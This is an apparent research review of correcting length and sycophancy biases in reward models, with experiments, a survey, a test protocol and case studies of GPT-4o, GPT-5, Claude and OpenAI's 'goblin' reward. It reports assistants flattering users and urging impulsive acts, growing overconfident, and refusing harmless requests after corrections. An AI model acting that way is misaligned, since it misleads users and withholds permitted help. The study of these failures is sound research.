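Four policies were trained with different random seeds at each of three length penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12.

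The confidence test used 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each policy answered them and stated the probability that each answer was right. The sycophancy test used other questions and measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when challenged. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
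| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between the policy's average confidence and its accuracy widened from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence for the rest. The policy's confidence also became less reliable for telling which answers were right.

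It is plausible that pressure moved from length to confidence, but the evidence is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers that the new policies wrote. They also measured confidence as a stated probability on trivia questions, which may not match the tone of ordinary answers.

The harm seems to depend on the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. The λ = 4 penalty returned answers to roughly their original length, and its side effects were small enough to be due to chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than they were originally, but the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at that setting ran from 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

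Sycophancy did not change significantly. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when challenged, which left limited room for an increase. Length and sycophancy may be linked in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the posters to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably linked to length. Their conference abstract describes a link that reverses direction depending on the judge, but the updated paper no longer includes this claim.

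### What carries over to corrected data

This experiment changed the reward directly, not the preference data. The sufficiency theorem still applies to a data correction because it requires only the answers of two policies, however the developer produced those policies. The impossibility proof covers corrections applied to a reward, including the reward implied by a DPO policy. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same problem with edited data but don't prove it.

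The rise in confidence under a length penalty may not occur when the dataset is balanced by length instead. A length penalty reduces the reward with every token, including the tokens in a useful caveat. Balancing only stops length from predicting which response is preferred, so it gives the policy less reason to cut caveats.

Correcting data can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in which researchers reweighted preference pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. Accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight taught the reward model to favour refusals of harmless requests. The researchers didn't train a policy, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

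### Length penalties in other experiments

Park and colleagues' penalty for DPO has the same form in theory as the one in the GRPO experiment. On Reddit summaries, their penalty lowered the policy's win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is larger than chance would explain. Each result came from a single training run. The penalty also left some length bias. In 11 of 12 penalized settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in DPO's implied reward for the policy's own answers.

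Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three larger models using PPO with a fixed length penalty. The models' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The researchers didn't compare refusal rates with and without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

Researchers also penalize length when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes performance worse. A common formula gives a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token. If the penalty is 0.0009 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.1. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that accuracy can collapse when correct answers get barely more reward than wrong ones. Its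 alternative adds the length term to 1, which keeps the reward for long correct answers well above the reward for wrong ones.

The training algorithm may cause some of the damage. *DLER* (2025) used the simplest length penalty, which cuts off answers that run too long. Under GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition math kept falling. When *DLER* normalized rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group of answers, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. It ended around 3% higher than GRPO's with about the same number of tokens. Lamparth and colleagues used only GRPO, so their model might have lost less accuracy with a different algorithm.

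Leaving out the length penalty can also be a mistake. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly without one, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. Choosing the penalty's strength takes some trial and error. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that outputs became too long whether the length reward had less weight than the accuracy reward or more.

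### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing corrections for length bias. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method fits a smooth curve to scores against length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. The probe method from *One Bias After Another* finds a direction in the reward model's internal numbers that separates long answers from short ones, then removes it.

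A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected each reward model's highest-scoring answer with and without calibration. Calibration seemed to work when they pooled all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, as the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores essays above one-line replies but gives a slightly higher score to the shorter of two essays on the same topic. Longer answers score higher overall, so subtracting that overall trend would increase the advantage of short essays. The table therefore shows the correlation between length and score within prompts. The win rates compare the corrected reward model's picks with the original's, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no difference.

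| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
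| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Their picks after calibration were slightly worse for two models and slightly better for the other two. On grade-school math, calibration lowered the Ai2 model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

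The probe brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the picks for four reward models. It made the Ai2 model's picks worse, even though that model started with little length bias.

Most of these differences in win rate are small. The comparison isn't fully independent, because three of the researchers had helped develop the probe. The researchers ran the calibration at its standard setting and didn't tune it for each reward model. They also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

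### What the survey found

The survey of 30 published works on correcting reward bias sorts them into three groups:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the researchers didn't track enough side effects | 12 |
| The researchers didn't isolate or measure the effect on the policy's true quality | 13 |

The methods in the first group don't always fail. Singhal and colleagues' length balancing worked well on technical answers, and the failures of the calibration and probe methods appeared only in the re-test. Some of the losses also depend on AI judges that may favour longer answers.

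RRM, which recombines answers across prompts, and CROME are two of the twelve works with promising but incomplete evidence. CROME tracked more than most. Its DPO policy wrote slightly shorter answers than one trained with an ordinary reward model, while best-of-N selection with CROME refused 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more harmless requests. None of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained policy's answers.

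Tracking several traits after training is feasible, as the tests of Preference Feature Preservation and BiasReducer showed.

### Is the standard too strict?

The definition of success is probably too strict for a developer deciding whether to use a correction. It allows no change in any other unwanted trait, even an improvement. A length correction that also made answers less sycophantic would fall under "success with a side effect". A modest side effect may also be acceptable if the answers are much better overall.

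Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a trait as unchanged if the measured difference is within the margin of error. But the margin is wide in a small study, so a serious side effect can go undetected, and so narrow in a very large one that a trivial difference can count as a change. Testing more traits also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 14% for three independent traits with a 95% confidence level for each. Deciding before training how large a difference must be to matter avoids some of these problems and resembles an alternative that Lamparth and colleagues mention.

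The standard is more reasonable for researchers who say they have removed a bias without side effects. Measuring confidence and sycophancy takes little work once a policy exists, and the GRPO experiment gives a specific reason to check confidence. If a test finds no side effects, that result applies only to the traits tested, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. The survey has no certified successes because measurements are missing, so many of the methods may still work.

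### A test protocol

A developer can start with a test that doesn't require training a new policy. They sample 64 answers from the starting model for each of several hundred prompts, then select the answer that the old reward model scores highest and the one that the corrected reward model scores highest. Comparing the two sets of selected answers can reveal a large side effect of the correction within hours.

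The developer can also use the same answers to roughly forecast the effects of training. They weight each answer by e^(score/β), the factor that training under a KL penalty applies in theory, and calculate the weighted average length, confidence and accuracy. The forecast is unreliable if training would favour answers that the starting model rarely writes.

The full test has five steps:

1. Choose the measures, and decide how large a change in each would matter.
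2. Pick two starting models from different families. The same correction can help one and harm the other.
3. Train each starting model on the old data and on the corrected data, with the same settings and number of steps. Four seeds for each combination would require 16 training runs.
4. Give all the policies the same new prompts. Measure the target bias, length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.
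5. Compare the old-data and new-data policies separately for each starting model.

The developer should test correctness with open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since the loss appeared on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. For tasks without a known answer, the judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the reward and should use different criteria. A bias can shrink just because the policy trained less, so the developer should also record each policy's KL distance from its starting model and the standard deviation of the reward scores.

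Suppose a developer has balanced a dataset to stop a policy from padding its answers. These results are invented:

| Measure | Smallest change that matters | Model A, old data → new data | Model B, old data → new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with padding (target) | 5 points | 40% → 22% | 38% → 19% |
| Average length | 20 words | 310 → 245 | 295 → 230 |
| Average stated confidence | 3 points | 74% → 75% | 75% → 82% |
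| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 5 points | 31% → 29% | 33% → 35% |
| Open-ended questions answered correctly | 3 points | 62% → 66% | 60% → 54% |
| **Outcome** | | **Success** | **Substitution** |

The correction removed about half the padding in both models' output, so it would pass a test of padding alone in both cases. Model A also became more accurate, while Model B became less accurate and more confident. Averaging the two models' results would hide Model B's loss of accuracy, because average accuracy fell by only one point, from 61% to 60%.

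With 2,000 questions, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two policies is about three points. Variation between training runs can add much more uncertainty. In the GRPO experiment, each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions, yet the interval at λ = 8 was 23 points wide. Adding training runs would have narrowed it more than adding questions.

The developer can retrain Model B with weaker corrections, for example by removing only a quarter, half or three quarters of the pairs that full balancing would delete. If one of the resulting policies is more accurate than the old-data policy, the full correction was too strong. If none is, the deleted pairs probably contained something necessary for training Model B, and the developer should look for a different correction.

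## What developers report changing in deployed assistants

Companies that run assistants rarely publish controlled tests of a data correction. Their post-mortems, research posts and system cards (reports on a model's training and safety tests, published at its release) describe actual corrections for sycophancy, wordiness and some more unusual habits. But each version of an assistant differs from the last in many ways, so comparing two versions rarely shows what any one correction achieved.

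### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and included changes involving newer data and ChatGPT's memory of its users.

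OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that look harmless separately can cause problems together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest answer's total reward is 0.5 points higher than a flattering one's. The thumbs signal narrows that gap by 0.3 points, and two other changes narrow it by 0.15 each. With any one of these changes, the honest answer still scores higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself.

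OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish results for a model trained without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered skills such as math and coding as well as chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm caused by malicious users.

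OpenAI also ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the update.

The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, training on their clicks makes the model more agreeable, and a test that counts those clicks then shows the change as an improvement.

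Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That judgement is reasonable, but it was made in hindsight. The company doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable their impressions are.

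### What OpenAI did, promised and later changed

In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback. Its longer post-mortem a few days later concentrated on testing. That August, OpenAI reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback".

| Date in 2025 | Action or promise | What it affects |
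|---|---|---|
| April 27 | Changed the system prompt | The model's instructions |
| April 28 | Began restoring the previous version | The whole model |
| Late April | Promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight | Feedback and reward |
| May 2 | Promised sycophancy tests before release, and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good | Testing |
| August 4 | Reported a change in how it uses feedback | Feedback or reward, with no details |
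| August 7 | Released GPT-5, trained with a sycophancy score | Reward |

OpenAI rolled back the entire update, which stopped the harm but didn't show which part of the update had caused it. OpenAI came closest to describing a correction to the feedback itself in its August 4 statement, but didn't explain there whether it had removed the thumbs signal, given it less weight or filtered the clicks.

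Measuring long-term satisfaction could also introduce a bias. OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is less impulsive than clicking, but people may also return because the assistant flatters them.

### Training GPT-5 against a sycophancy score

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, then used the score as a reward signal in training. This changed the reward without correcting any bias in existing preference labels.

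| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in sycophancy among real users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest version) | 0.145 | Baseline |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | Not reported |

The figures for real users come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests. They are useful because the offline test uses prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, and these may not represent ordinary use. OpenAI had withdrawn the April version months earlier, so the drop from the baseline is more than a recovery from that failure.

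Even so, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 also differed in many other ways. OpenAI doesn't say who or what assigned the scores, or whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test results. If the same grader did both, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader accepts.

GPT-5 did not appear to become less accurate in exchange. The share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast model than for GPT-4o, and 44% fewer of its answers had a major factual error. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. These comparisons don't measure how confident the answers sounded.

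After some users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI again responded to feedback by making its model friendlier. It added small touches such as "Good question", according to a company notice quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. This time, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures.

### What later system cards measure

Later in 2025, OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

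By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had expanded its standard pre-release checks to include tests for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). This partly filled a gap from the GPT-4o case, when those checks did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance.

The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and of the card for a later ChatGPT update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), cover emotional reliance but don't give a separate sycophancy score. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, an assistant can endorse a user's bad business plan without creating any emotional attachment. Readers therefore can't use those sections to tell whether GPT-5's gains on sycophancy lasted.

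OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among its alignment improvements. Its overview doesn't explain what those changes were, and it highlights results on matters such as staying within authorized limits.

### Anthropic's relationship advice data

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a correction that began with an audit of real conversations instead of an audit of preference labels. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of those conversations.

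The sycophancy rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Anthropic started with relationships because the topic was common enough to account for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. In a typical failure, Claude heard one side of a dispute and agreed that the other person was in the wrong.

User pressure seemed to be part of the cause. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it.

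Anthropic used these findings to create new training data in three steps:

1. The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic answers, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They built synthetic conversations about relationships that contained these patterns.
3. Claude wrote two answers to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well it followed Anthropic's constitution, a public document on how Claude should behave.

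This resembles adding answer pairs to a dataset, although Anthropic doesn't explain whether the grades became preference labels or a direct reward.

In the test, new models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through Claude's feedback button. This is harder than starting a new conversation because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and also improved across personal guidance as a whole.

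Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because it had no version of the model trained without that data. The wider improvement may have come from the relationship-advice training carrying over to other topics, or from some other change between the two versions that reduced sycophancy everywhere.

The test conversations may also favour the new model. They were selected because earlier models had failed on them, which puts any model whose failures were used at a disadvantage. A random sample of new conversations would avoid this.

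Claude also graded the training and test answers, although the researchers checked a few of the test grades by hand. The classifier scored answers on frankness and willingness to push back, so a model that disagreed with users who were right could score well. The published results don't include a test for this overcorrection.

### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's most detailed public audit of a reward signal concerns ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with a playful style.

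The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because the answers were to the same task, the difference can't be due to some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores. But the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage.

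The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI found many examples containing the creatures in the data for a later training stage, in which models learn to imitate selected answers. Some of that data comes from earlier models, so a habit that one reward encourages can end up in the next model's training data.

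OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. Filtering required some care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The published figures don't show whether the data filter worked. GPT-5.4 used the words less, but OpenAI attributes that drop to retiring the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding assistant.

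This case shows why an audit should cover every reward, including those meant for a small group of users. It also shows that removing a biased reward late may not end the habit, which may already be in the data for the next model.

### Correcting scores for length

For verbosity, OpenAI has published a correction to its test scores. HealthBench grades answers to health questions with rubrics, which can reward longer answers. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI began adjusting the scores for length:

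adjusted score = original score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1,724 characters per response and scored 47.9, which the formula adjusts to 49.6. GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922 characters and scored 50.9, which the formula adjusts to 51.4. The adjustment shrinks the newer model's lead from 3.0 points to 1.8, so by this estimate about 40% of its apparent gain came from longer responses.

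OpenAI calculated the length penalty by running several models at different verbosity settings, but these settings may also change what an answer covers. The penalty ranges from 0.20 points per 500 characters on one version of HealthBench to 3.92 on another.

The adjustment changes only the score, but the cards also report how much each model wrote. HealthBench Professional, in the last column, tests answers written for clinicians.

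| Model | HealthBench, original score | HealthBench, adjusted score | Average length (characters) | Average length, Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 49.6 | 2,208 | 2,973 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 50.6 | 2,145 | 2,872 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 49.6 | 1,724 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 51.4 | 1,922 | 2,775 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 52.1 | 55.0 | 1,514 | 2,894 |

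OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised more concise answers, with less unnecessary formatting and fewer gratuitous emojis. But the model's answers were 11% longer than its predecessor's on HealthBench and 21% longer on HealthBench Professional. Answers to everyday questions may still have become shorter, but the announcement gives no average. A caption in the Malay edition mentions 30.2% fewer words, but only for a single answer about a talkative coworker.

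The August 2026 update is better supported. GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench answers were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's and scored higher even without the length adjustment. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common on medical, legal and financial prompts.

That announcement also promises tighter formatting and an assistant that corrects users when agreeing wouldn't help them. It includes no measurements of either and doesn't link the shorter answers to any change in preference data or reward.

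### What companies don't publish about raters

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 all say that the training data includes information from users and from "human trainers and researchers". Their sections on training data don't describe the instructions trainers receive or how OpenAI checks trainers' choices for bias, so outsiders can't tell from them whether OpenAI rewrote its rating guidelines after the GPT-4o failure.

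OpenAI's published Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but it describes how the model should behave rather than how a rater should compare two answers. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to a published rating guide, because a copy of Claude graded answers about relationships against it. Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable accounts of correcting a deployed assistant's preference labels.

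Developers of open models have published more, including Nvidia's rater guidelines and Ai2's comparison of Olmo 3 with and without its length filter.
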